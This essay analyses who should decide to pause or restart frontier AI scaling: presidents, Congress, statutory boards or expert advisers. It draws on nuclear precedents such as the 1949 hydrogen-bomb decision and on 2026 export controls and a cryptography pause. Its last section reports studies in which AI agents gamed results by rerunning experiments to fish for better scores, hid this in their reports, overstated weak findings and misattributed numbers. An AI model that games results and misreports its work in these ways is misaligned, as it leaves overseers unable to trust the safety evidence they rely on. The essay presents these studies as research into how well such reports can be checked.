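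The Commerce Department let selected government organizations use Mythos again on June 26. Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing his department's evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The episode lasted 18 days. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity and confine Mythos to approved US organizations.

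The order was a weak way to hold scaling because, like most controls on release, it left Anthropic free to train successors to the two models. Within the company, it restricted foreign staff, and Rozenshtein warns that such controls might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. A hold depends on those researchers having access to existing models.

The order also came from an administration that was already fighting Anthropic in court. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries. According to a legal brief summarized by the Society for the Rule of Law, that designation was a pretext for punishing the company's speech. Whether or not the brief is right, the dispute gave people a reason to doubt the June order. They would have the same reason to doubt a justified emergency stop if it came from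 an official with a known grudge. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

### A pause by request

By late 2026 the government appears to have obtained something closer to a hold on one subject, AI-powered cryptography research, by asking for it. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026) cites two anonymous sources who told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused this research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's code-breaking agency. One of them said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. However, VandeHei (2026) says in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that it is unclear whether every company complied. He reports that the companies had not broken modern encryption but thought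 they plausibly could with enough computing power.

In their joint statement of December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) say that while testing unreleased models they separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and promptly told the government. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their internal and commercial models from helping develop new attacks. They do not mention a pause, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries.

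A request can work fast and in secret. These talks began in the summer and stayed hidden for months. VandeHei also describes the NSA as the only federal agency able to test the top models for weaknesses and handle an encryption crisis. But nobody has published a condition for ending the pause or named who may end it. The agency is now considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

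One source said the pause set Anthropic back nearly two months. By some estimates, Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, but comparing the two figures overstates the loss, because the pause covered a single field and the 90 days refer to the models' general abilities. The effect on staff could last longer. The other source said some foreign cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research Americans could not. The same objection would apply to a presidential hold on scaling.

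Sam Altman of OpenAI said the government was right to make this kind of decision, but he called encryption "a little bit of special case". A request to stop all scaling might get a different answer.

The request fits a wider pattern of informal control. In September, six AI companies and President Trump signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and self-police. The White House's AI task force adopted a charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). VandeHei reports that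 the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without saying so publicly. If VandeHei is right, the president already has a say over some models before release, through officials the president can replace.

### Four designs

Congress could leave the decision with the president or divide it in several ways. The ratings below are judgments based on the law and the precedents, because nobody has tried any of these designs on AI.

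| Design | Speed | Secrecy | Expertise | Legitimacy | How easily undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The president alone | Minutes | High; a few aides need to know | Whatever advice the president chooses to take | An elected official, but only one, who may gain from a restart | A president can reverse the decision the same day |
| The president, with a duty to inform Congress | Minutes for a stop; weeks for a restart if there is a waiting period | Fairly high; a committee and its staff know | The same, with questions from committee staff | Better, because members of both parties see the evidence | The decision as easily as above; the duty only by a new law |
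| A board created by statute | Hours for a stop, weeks for a restart | Fairly high, if members hold clearances | Potentially the best | Indirect; nobody elects the members | A new law can abolish the board, and a president can dismiss its members |
| A restart only after Congress votes for it | Weeks at best | Low; 535 members are involved | Low without outside advice | The strongest | A new law can remove the requirement |

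The case for letting the president decide alone is strongest for an emergency stop. A president is always on call, receives secret intelligence about foreign rivals, and can order the armed forces to protect a data center. Voters also know whom to blame. For a restart, speed matters less, and the same concentration of power becomes dangerous. A president who ordered a hold because engineers were alarmed could lift it days later at the urging of a contractor or a general. Presidents also change their minds about their own orders. Lawfare describes an executive order on AI that was dropped after a few last-minute phone calls, even though it claimed no mandatory authority.

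### Keeping Congress informed

A duty to inform Congress would add scrutiny without delaying a halt. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which transferred the nuclear program from the army to the Atomic Energy Commission, a body of five civilians appointed by the president with the Senate's consent. The commission owned nearly all the country's fissile material and the plants that made it, so it was about as close to a consolidated project as the United States has ever had.

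The act also set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy with nine senators and nine representatives, no more than five from each chamber belonging to the same party. The commission had to keep this committee "fully and currently informed", so commissioners could not wait until they thought a matter important enough to report. The committee had its own staff and handled atomic energy legislation for both chambers. Its members could learn the subject over many years, a chance few members of Congress have had with AI.

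The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was well informed, but it became a promoter of the technology it oversaw, and its chairman pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb. Secrecy made it hard for the rest of Congress to check the committee's judgment. Congress abolished the committee in 1977. An AI committee might also come to promote the technology it oversees, particularly if its members represented districts with large data centers, and might push for a restart before the board was ready.

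A president may also break the duty to report. In January 1986 Ronald Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and told the director of the Central Intelligence Agency not to inform Congress, although the law required reports to the intelligence committees. Congress learned of the sales that November, after a Lebanese magazine reported them. A hold statute could reduce this risk by having the audit and risk-monitoring teams report directly to the committee, so that it did not depend on the White House for the information.

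Congress could also require the president to notify the committee some weeks before a restart. A 30-day wait would give Congress a chance to pass a law blocking the restart. The wait would be of little use if Congress could not act in time or if the president vetoed the law.

### An independent board after *Trump v. Slaughter*

The argument for a statutory board is that specialists with long terms would judge technical safety cases better than politicians facing an election. A board also keeps its knowledge when a president leaves. The 1946 act created such a board, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the laboratories but could produce atomic bombs only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year. An AI statute could likewise require both the board's approval and the president's order before a restart.

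The 1946 act also gave commissioners some independence by letting a president dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court had upheld the same protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). The Court overruled that decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, by a vote of 6 to 3, with Chief Justice John Roberts writing the majority opinion, the law firm Paul, Weiss reports. Another firm, Morgan Lewis (2026), explains that the president must now be able to dismiss principal officers without giving a reason if they exercise executive power.

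If the project needs a board's approval to train a model, that board would almost certainly exercise executive power. According to DLA Piper (2026), the dissenting justices listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies whose heads a president could now remove at will. That commission is one of the main models for an AI safety board.

The exceptions are narrow. Roberts accepted that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, but his examples were the ordinary federal courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). In a companion case, *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted 5 to 4 to let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, keep her post while her lawsuit went on. Even that ruling rested on a limited ground, which the National Constitution Center describes as the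 administration's failure to let her argue her case before Trump fired her. An AI board would struggle to show that it resembled a central bank. According to DLA Piper, the Court also left open whether Congress may protect judges on specialized courts, such as the Court of Federal Claims, from removal.

Congress could try to use the exception for courts by having federal judges approve restarts, much as judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approve secret wiretaps. Judges with life tenure would be very hard to intimidate, but they would know little about AI and might hear only the project's side. Whether the Constitution lets judges license a training run is also uncertain. Congress could not keep the power to dismiss board members for itself, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress may remove officers who carry out the law only by impeachment.

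A more promising approach is to let the president dismiss board members but make it harder to get a restart by doing so. Suppose a five-member board refuses a restart by 3 to 2, and the president fires the three who voted no. If the statute requires four Senate-confirmed members for any approval, the remaining two cannot approve anything, and the hold continues until the Senate confirms at least two replacements. The statute should also forbid temporary appointments to the board, or the president could fill the seats without waiting for the Senate. These rules would not stop a president whose party controlled the Senate and was willing to confirm loyalists quickly.

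If nobody filled the seats, the same rule could freeze the project for years without Congress having decided to freeze it. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, lacked enough members to decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022.

*Slaughter* concerns principal officers, the top officials who answer directly to the president. It did not settle how far Congress may protect lower-ranking staff from removal, such as the duty officer who carries out an emergency stop. Protection for that post could therefore be more durable than protection for the board.

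### Requiring a vote of Congress

Elected representatives would have the best claim to accept a serious risk on the public's behalf, but one chamber cannot do so by its own vote. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the House alone had overturned the attorney general's decision not to deport Jagdish Chadha. The Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and sending it to the president. A statute may therefore forbid any restart until Congress passes a joint resolution of approval, which goes to the president for signature like any other bill, but it may not let the Senate, the House or a committee veto a restart.

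Who can block a restart depends on whether Congress must vote to approve it or vote to stop it. If the president could go ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against it, the president would veto the resolution, and 34 of the 100 senators could protect the restart because an override needs two-thirds of both chambers. If a restart required approval instead, 51 senators could stop it, or only 41 if the Senate's filibuster applied, since ending debate usually takes 60 votes. The statute could require a vote within 30 days and rule out a filibuster, although either chamber can later change its own procedures.

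Congress can move quickly when its leaders want to. In 2008 it approved a nuclear cooperation agreement with India three weeks after President George W. Bush submitted it. Approving a restart would be harder, because much of the evidence would be secret and most members would depend on other people's accounts of it. An open debate might also reveal to foreign governments what the project's models could do. The vote would make most sense after the board had stated how large it thought the risk was, leaving Congress to decide whether the country should take it.

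Congress can also withhold money for a restart. It approves most spending every year, so either chamber can block the funds by refusing to pass them. Congress ended funding for US combat in Indochina from August 15, 1973, and the bombing of Cambodia stopped that day. A cutoff would have less effect on a contracted project, because the company could train with money from its customers. To prevent that, the statute would need to forbid the training as well as the spending.

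Congress has had less success with deadlines. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends forces into hostilities must withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 at most, unless Congress authorizes them to stay. In 2011 American forces took part in the air campaign in Libya for more than seven months. The Obama administration argued that the deadline did not apply because the operation did not amount to "hostilities". On one day in June the House voted 295 to 123 against authorizing the campaign and then 238 to 180 against restricting money for it. Courts have repeatedly dismissed lawsuits by members of Congress who tried to enforce the resolution.

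A hold statute could fail in the same way if it limited "training a more capable model", because lawyers for the executive could describe a six-month run as an improvement to an existing model. A limit stated in effective compute would leave less room for this. Personal liability for the managers who carried out unauthorized training would also help, because they could not assume that a court would stay out of the dispute.

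The National Emergencies Act of 1976 failed for a different reason. Emergencies under the act end after a year unless the president renews them, and each chamber is supposed to consider every six months whether to end them. For more than four decades, presidents have renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979, and Congress held no vote on ending any emergency until 2019. That year both chambers voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override the veto. An expiry date for a hold on scaling would provide little control if the president alone could renew the hold.

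### What Washington proposed in 2026

None of the main federal measures of 2026 specified who would decide on a hold. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* dates the executive order on advanced AI to June 2. The order rejected licensing, but ten days later the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic imposed a license requirement on two models. The order did not protect the company from this, because it left Commerce's existing powers in place.

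OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law published on June 2, would require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test the most capable models before public release, once it had enough expertise. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. OpenAI says that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI development. CAISI would supply information for such a decision, but the blueprint gives no public body the authority to slow a developer down.

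In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of the blueprint from the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) argues that the evaluation would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff to keep up. She also points out that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. A hold on scaling would need that measurement. The blueprint does ask for regular outside assessments of companies' internal use of highly capable models, which would help in a hold because release tests come too late to catch internal use.

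At about the same time, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan discussion draft of a Great American AI Act. Anthropic published its own plan eight days after OpenAI's. Khan describes Anthropic's plan as a testing system like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse deployments that failed. This would be a real stopping power, but like the one Senate negotiators later discussed, it would cover only deployment. Rozenshtein notes that Amodei wanted the plan to include protection against political favoritism.

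### Parliamentary states and China

In a parliamentary state such as Britain, the prime minister usually has a majority in the legislature, so a required vote is easier to win and is a weaker check. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations at once, but the regulations lapse after seven days unless both houses approve them. This procedure would suit an emergency stop. Governments can still lose important votes, as David Cameron did in 2013 when the House of Commons rejected military action in Syria by 285 to 272. Parliament can also remove a prime minister through a vote of no confidence, without waiting for an election or proving misconduct. But a government with a secure majority could repeal the whole arrangement in a few days.

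In China, the Communist Party leadership would decide. The National People's Congress, the legislature, has never voted down a bill the leadership put before it, and courts do not overrule the Party. The leadership could start or end a hold quickly, whatever the written rules were. In practice, safety would depend on whether engineers could get bad news to the few people at the top, and whether those people wanted to hear it.

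## Choosing technical experts and deciding whether their word binds

Few politicians could judge a safety case for a frontier model unaided, so most designs for the decision process give technical experts some part in it. The designs differ in how much weight the experts' judgment carries. A president might be free to ignore it, have to answer it in writing, or be unable to go ahead without the experts' approval. The United States has used all three arrangements for nuclear technology.

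### Advice, answered advice and approval

Secretary of War Henry Stimson set up the Interim Committee in May 1945, with President Truman's approval, to advise on the atomic bomb and postwar nuclear policy. Three of its eight members were scientists or engineers who ran wartime research. Four physicists from the bomb project, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, sat on a separate science panel and had no vote. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that the panel existed partly to appease scientists who feared an arms race with the Soviet Union.

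The panel reported that it saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb in war. Many of the physicists' colleagues disagreed. Seven scientists in Chicago signed the Franck Report, which called for a demonstration first, and 70 signed Leo Szilard's petition to the president. The petition moved slowly through army channels, and Truman almost certainly never read it. He heard the panel's opinion but had no reliable way of learning that many scientists did not share it.

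The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988, has more standing. It oversees safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons plants and cannot order the department to act, but the energy secretary must answer its recommendations. The statute gives the secretary 45 days to publicly accept or reject a recommendation (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2023). If the secretary rejects it, the board can repeat or revise it, and the secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision and explain it to Congress. When the board finds an imminent or severe threat, the president decides whether to accept its recommendation.

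Energy secretaries have accepted most of the board's recommendations, perhaps because a written refusal would look bad after an accident. The procedure would suit a restart less well. Including the 30 days the secretary gets to comment on a draft, a dispute can last 105 days, longer than many proposed holds. The duty to publish also excludes classified information, and most of what an AI board wrote would be classified. A refusal would then embarrass the secretary only if the answer went to a congressional committee with security clearances.

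The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can refuse to license a civilian reactor, and a company may not run one without its permission. Under the U.S. Code's *Establishment and transfers*, three of the five commissioners make a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so two commissioners can settle a matter when only three attend. An AI board that copied this rule could approve a restart with two votes.

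| | Interim Committee | Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Eight members, plus a science panel of four | Five | Five |
| Who appoints | The secretary of war, with the president's approval | The president, with the Senate's consent | The president, with the Senate's consent |
| Party balance | No rule | At most three members from one party | At most three members from one party |
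| Expertise | No rule | Members must be respected experts in nuclear safety | No rule |
| Term | No fixed term | Five years | Five years |
| Force of its word | Advice | Advice that the secretary must answer | Binding |

Politicians can still influence a body whose decisions are binding. Breakthrough Journal's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* notes that presidents and Congress have always influenced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission through appointments. One commissioner's term ends every June 30, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The NRC*, so a president who fills each seat on time will have chosen three of the five commissioners within about two and a half years of taking office. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can probably dismiss commissioners as well.

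The weapons safety board shows how an expert body can fail while its statute stays in force. Energy Department officials must give it "prompt and unfettered access" to facilities and information, though they may refuse anyone who lacks a clearance or does not need the material. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that the board's chair told Congress in the summer of 2026 that the department had withheld unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous activities and operational databases. By August the board had only one member left, according to *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (nuclear-news, 2026), an advocacy post that blames administrations of both parties for leaving seats empty.

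Congress had tried to prevent this. A president who does not nominate a replacement within 180 days must explain the delay to a Senate committee. If the board loses its quorum, the chair may issue recommendations for up to a year, but only if another member agrees, so a sole remaining member cannot use this power. If an AI project needs its experts' approval, the work stops when their seats are empty, and a president who wants a restart has a reason to fill them. The work continues without the experts if they can only advise.

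The board oversees plants that already exist, and if the secretary ignores a warning, the board can repeat it the next year. A mistaken restart of scaling might leave no second chance, which is the main argument for making the experts' approval binding.

### The hydrogen bomb decision of 1949–50

An unusually full record survives of President Truman overruling his technical advisers on whether to build a weapon far more dangerous than the atomic bomb. Truman announced the first Soviet atomic test on September 23, 1949. Some scientists and officials wanted to respond by developing the "Super", a hydrogen bomb. The parallel with restarting AI scaling is loose because nobody had ordered a hold on such work, but the government also had to decide whether to develop a new capability that a rival might be pursuing.

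The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that ran the nuclear program, asked its General Advisory Committee for advice. The president had appointed the committee's nine scientists and engineers, and Oppenheimer chaired it. The committee met on October 29 and 30, 1949, and heard from the State Department, an intelligence specialist and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb at that time (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

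They disagreed about how far to go beyond that. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, thought the United States should never build a hydrogen bomb. They argued that building one would not deter the Soviet Union from doing the same, and that ordinary atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they would renounce it only if the Soviet Union made the same pledge.

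On November 9, the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission sent Truman a memorandum, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949). They agreed on the technical outlook. The weapon would be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, have a better than even chance of working, and take at least three years to develop. The Soviet Union could probably build one in about the same time.

They split 3 to 2 on what to do. David Lilienthal, the chairman, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised against developing the bomb at that time. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about arms control and, if that failed, to build the bomb provided the Defense Department agreed. Smyth, the only scientist of the five, added that a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed.

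The commissioners wrote that they would be remiss to act only as experts on cost and feasibility, so they also gave their views on diplomacy and public opinion. They had not yet settled one safety question, whether the radioactivity from perhaps ten such bombs might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, but they hoped for a tentative answer soon. Under a safety-case rule, the program would have had to answer that question before going ahead.

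The only members of Congress who knew enough to slow the decision sat on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and they were trying to speed it up. Committee members had just visited the laboratories at Berkeley and Los Alamos and returned, the commissioners reported, with "enthusiasm for an immediate program, at highest priority." Senator Brien McMahon, the chairman, planned to convene the full committee within weeks, and the commissioners gave this as a reason for Truman to decide early. McMahon wrote to Truman that month urging him to build the bomb. He had also told his staff to study the bomb in relation to international control, according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1950).

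On November 19 Truman gave the question to a special committee of the National Security Council, made up of Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and Lilienthal. Johnson favored the bomb, and in January he sent Truman a supporting paper from the Joint Chiefs without going through the other two. Acheson came to favor at least finding out whether the bomb would work. Lilienthal wanted a broader review of nuclear policy first. The side that had won a majority on the commission was now outnumbered two to one on the committee.

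The three men brought Truman a joint recommendation on January 31, 1950. Lilienthal had signed it but told the president of his doubts. By later accounts, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, was told they could, and replied that the country had no choice. The meeting lasted about seven minutes. That day he announced that he had directed the commission to continue work on "all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. The order did not yet create a crash program, but by March he had made the work a matter of the highest urgency. A president who restarts AI scaling for a limited purpose could widen the restart just as quickly.

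If the commission's approval had been required, its 3 to 2 vote against the program would have stopped it in November. But the veto might not have lasted, because Lilienthal left office in February and his successor would have had the deciding vote. People also dispute whether a veto would have made anyone safer. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness. A board that can refuse a restart may face the same objection, and it could not answer by pointing to an excellent technical record.

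Everyone was also too confident about the technology. Calculations in 1950 showed that the design under discussion would probably not work, and the bomb the United States tested in 1952 depended on an idea from 1951. The commissioners had all agreed on the technical outlook, so polling them would not have revealed the mistake.

People later disagreed even about what the advisers had meant. Herbert York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* describes the opposition of Oppenheimer's committee as unanimous. The committee's ninth member, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe and had written to Oppenheimer that he could not conclude the country should hold back. The report mentioned his absence but not his opinion.

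At a security hearing in 1954, a lawyer asked Oppenheimer whether the phrase "We believe a super bomb should never be produced" ruled out only a crash program. Oppenheimer conceded, "It opposed the program", according to the transcript in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*. His opposition to the bomb was among the charges against him, and he lost his clearance. An AI board could avoid some of this confusion by voting on one written question and recording every member's view, including those of absent members. Members would also need protection against losing their clearances over a vote.

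### A board that judges safety but not strategy

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a civilian board whose decisions would bind the project. It would consist entirely of technical experts able to judge a safety case, and they would be full members, unlike the physicists of 1945. She would copy the appointment rules of the two nuclear boards and give members the same access to data centers, information and staff that on-site contractors have.

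An act of Congress would give the board power over large training runs and research uses of existing models. The board would not decide how the country used AI against its rivals or what to offer them in negotiations. A separate geopolitics division would track foreign progress and prepare for crises.

The narrow remit is partly meant to limit the power that board members gain. It also keeps intelligence about rivals away from the people who judge safety. Several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that exaggerated reports of German and Soviet progress had made the project reckless. Hastings-Woodhouse would also separate the geopolitics division from the teams building the models, because those teams might overstate a foreign threat to justify working faster.

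She admits that no clear line separates technical safety from strategy. Fear of falling behind might influence how much risk the board accepted, even if no member meant it to. Some uses of a model also raise both technical and strategic questions. The board could test whether a forecasting model invents misleading predictions, but engineering expertise would not help it predict how a rival government might react to American forecasts.

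Technical and political decisions are hardest to separate when somebody must decide how much risk is acceptable. Estimating that the chance of losing control of a model is one in 500 is technical work, at least in principle, but deciding that this is low enough is a political judgment about what the public should bear. Hastings-Woodhouse gives both tasks to the board. Congress could instead write the limit into law and have the board judge only whether a safety case meets it. A president who wanted to take more risk because a rival was close would then have to ask Congress for a higher limit rather than pressure the board for a lower estimate.

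Legislators may not want to set the risk limit themselves, because they would have to vote to accept some chance of catastrophe, such as one in 1,000. Congress left the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to set its own safety goals for reactors. Even if the law set a limit, the risk estimates would be so uncertain that a board could find the risk either above or below it.

A harder objection is that waiting has safety risks too. In an invented example, a restart today carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, and a restart in a year carries only 0.5 percent. But if waiting also creates a 10 percent chance that a careless rival gets there first, and such a rival would cause a catastrophe one time in five, the total risk of waiting is about 2.5 percent. A board that considered only its own project's models would refuse the restart, even though approving it would lower the risk to the world. That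 refusal is right only if the board's members have good reason to distrust the estimates about the rival, or if someone else has the authority to take those estimates into account.

The separation also works better in one direction than the other, because the board can stay out of diplomacy but its refusals will lead to diplomatic talks. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, if the project has stopped and sees no safe way forward, the United States would tell China, offer verifiable evidence of the danger and seek a treaty. Officials who dreaded those talks would have a reason to press the board for a different technical finding.

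### Checking the project from inside

The board would meet occasionally and review what the project's staff brought to it. Between meetings it would depend on the audit and risk-monitoring teams. Federal agencies already have inspectors general, who can demand records, issue subpoenas and hear from whistleblowers. The Defense Department's inspector general might automatically cover an AI project run under a defense contract, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, could also examine it.

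Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that either office has the technical skill to test an AI project's safety methods. She suggests a special inspector general for the project, like the one Congress created to oversee the reconstruction of Afghanistan. The inspector's team would look for flaws in the project's methods and check that staff followed the rules. The inspector could report directly to Congress but could also be dismissed, since President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025.

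The risk team would estimate the probability of each kind of disaster at every checkpoint and forecast several steps ahead, but it would have no say in what to do about the risks. Hastings-Woodhouse takes this distinction between measuring and managing risk from a 1983 National Research Council report on federal regulation, which warned that officials who do both may adjust the measurement to suit the policy. The council did not want separate staffs, because people who never talk to each other miss things. She thinks the stakes in AI justify them anyway, with weekly joint meetings to share information.

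Nobody has an established method for forecasting AI catastrophes, so the team's first estimates would be educated guesses. They would still be useful to the board if the team wrote them down before each step and compared them with what happened. For example, the team could forecast whether the next model would pass a certain hacking test, then check. A team that is often wrong about the next few months should not have much influence on the decision to restart.

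Staff who disagree with either team need a way to make someone respond. Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes channels for only reporting a concern to leaders from channels where someone must resolve it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the second kind for technical disputes, and an employee who loses before its review panel can appeal. For an AI project, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests auditors as panel members. In other agencies, fear of retaliation has kept people from using such channels, and those who used them have occasionally faced retaliation.

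A dissent should reach the board before it votes. The Atomic Energy Commission's 1949 memorandum is a good model because Lilienthal, Dean and Smyth each attached a statement of his reasoning, so Truman could see where they disagreed about facts and where they disagreed about policy. If a board forwarded staff dissents in the same way, someone could still ignore a petition like Szilard's, but they would have to do so knowingly.

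### Who counts as an expert

AI researchers disagree about who understands the risk of catastrophe, whereas nuclear engineers broadly agree on who is qualified to inspect a reactor. A board's vote on scaling could therefore depend on which experts it chooses. Hastings-Woodhouse cites surveys in which machine learning researchers in general expect dangerous AI later than people who work on safety do, and consider it less risky. Researchers at the leading companies expect it much sooner than academics do.

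Machine learning publications are a poor test of fitness for the board. In informal polling at NeurIPS, the field's main conference, many attendees did not recognize the term "artificial general intelligence". In a survey of 111 AI experts, most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and those who had were much more worried. Hastings-Woodhouse would choose members for their knowledge of loss of control and serious misuse, perhaps from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation or independent groups such as METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities. She would also consider people who test weapons systems for the Defense Department.

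Her criterion is sensible, but it would tend to select people who are already worried. This may be because studying the danger persuades people that it is real, or because worried people choose to study it. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish these explanations, so a president who wanted a quick restart could plausibly call the board biased and nominate eminent researchers who had never thought about the subject. The limit of three members from one party would not prevent this, since views about AI risk do not follow party lines closely.

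One remedy is to have someone other than the president draw up the list of candidates. The National Academy of Sciences keeps such a list for the weapons safety board, although the president doesn't have to choose from it. Candidates could also make forecasts about AI that could be checked within a year, so that senators could judge them on something besides reputation. Including at least one well-informed skeptic and one well-informed pessimist would also help, because each would know the weakest points in the other's argument.

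Conflict-of-interest rules would shrink the pool further. Members of the weapons safety board may not work for the Energy Department or its contractors, or have significant financial ties to them. In a consolidated project, most people with recent experience of frontier models would be employees or contractors, and many of the rest would own shares in the companies that did the work. A strict rule would leave mostly academics and former staff, whose knowledge would soon become outdated unless they had full access to the models. Requiring a cooling-off period and the sale of shares would probably exclude less expertise than a complete ban.

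### When the held models write the evidence

Even a competent and independent board could misjudge a restart if its evidence was bad. During a hold, existing models would do much of the alignment research and probably draft much of the safety case for their successors. Several studies from 2026 tested how far people can rely on research that AI agents write up.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), David Owen and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that neither had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 15 percent of the human method's gain once Owen and Bye allowed for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes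 that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

A board that read only the final reports would have believed that both methods worked. Owen and Bye learned otherwise by examining the transcripts and runs, so a board needs access to those too.

The agents' judgment was also weak on open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and $3,000 worth of model use to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose human authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both papers the agents wrote, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had presented weak negative results as substantial findings. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents mostly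 added caveats and continued in the same direction. But the AI reviewers had caught many of the problems that the human experts later raised, so a board might reasonably use models to look for faults.

Those experiments involved models from mid-2026. In November, Epoch AI tested six newer ones, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

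Many errors in such reports are hard to spot because the numbers are real. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed a public test in which only 21 of 135 agent-written papers had passed an integrity check. They labeled 256 numerical claims by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. A check that only searched the files for each number would have accepted 87 to 95 percent of these misplaced numbers.

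In a safety case, an error of this kind might be to give the deception rate measured in an early, harmless model as the rate for the model awaiting approval. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that traces a number to the run that produced it. Human reviewers agreed with 78 of the 85 claims it certified. It certified only about a quarter of all the claims, and most of the rest were also sound. A board could use a tool like this to decide which numbers its staff should check by hand.

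Agents do much better when the goal is clear. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. Their best methods significantly reduced each problem, and the improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods could also beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours and one attempt. Tests chosen in advance measured success, so the agents could not score well by writing persuasively. This is good evidence that a hold could produce useful research, but fixing ten known problems does not prove that a model has no unknown ones.

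Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* why the final judgment is the difficult part. They argue that a safety assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents are honest. Nobody can safely test whether a powerful model would misbehave if given the chance to do serious harm, so researchers rely on indirect evidence and must judge how much it proves. People often judge such questions badly, and agents trained to win human approval would tend to make the mistakes that people are least likely to notice.

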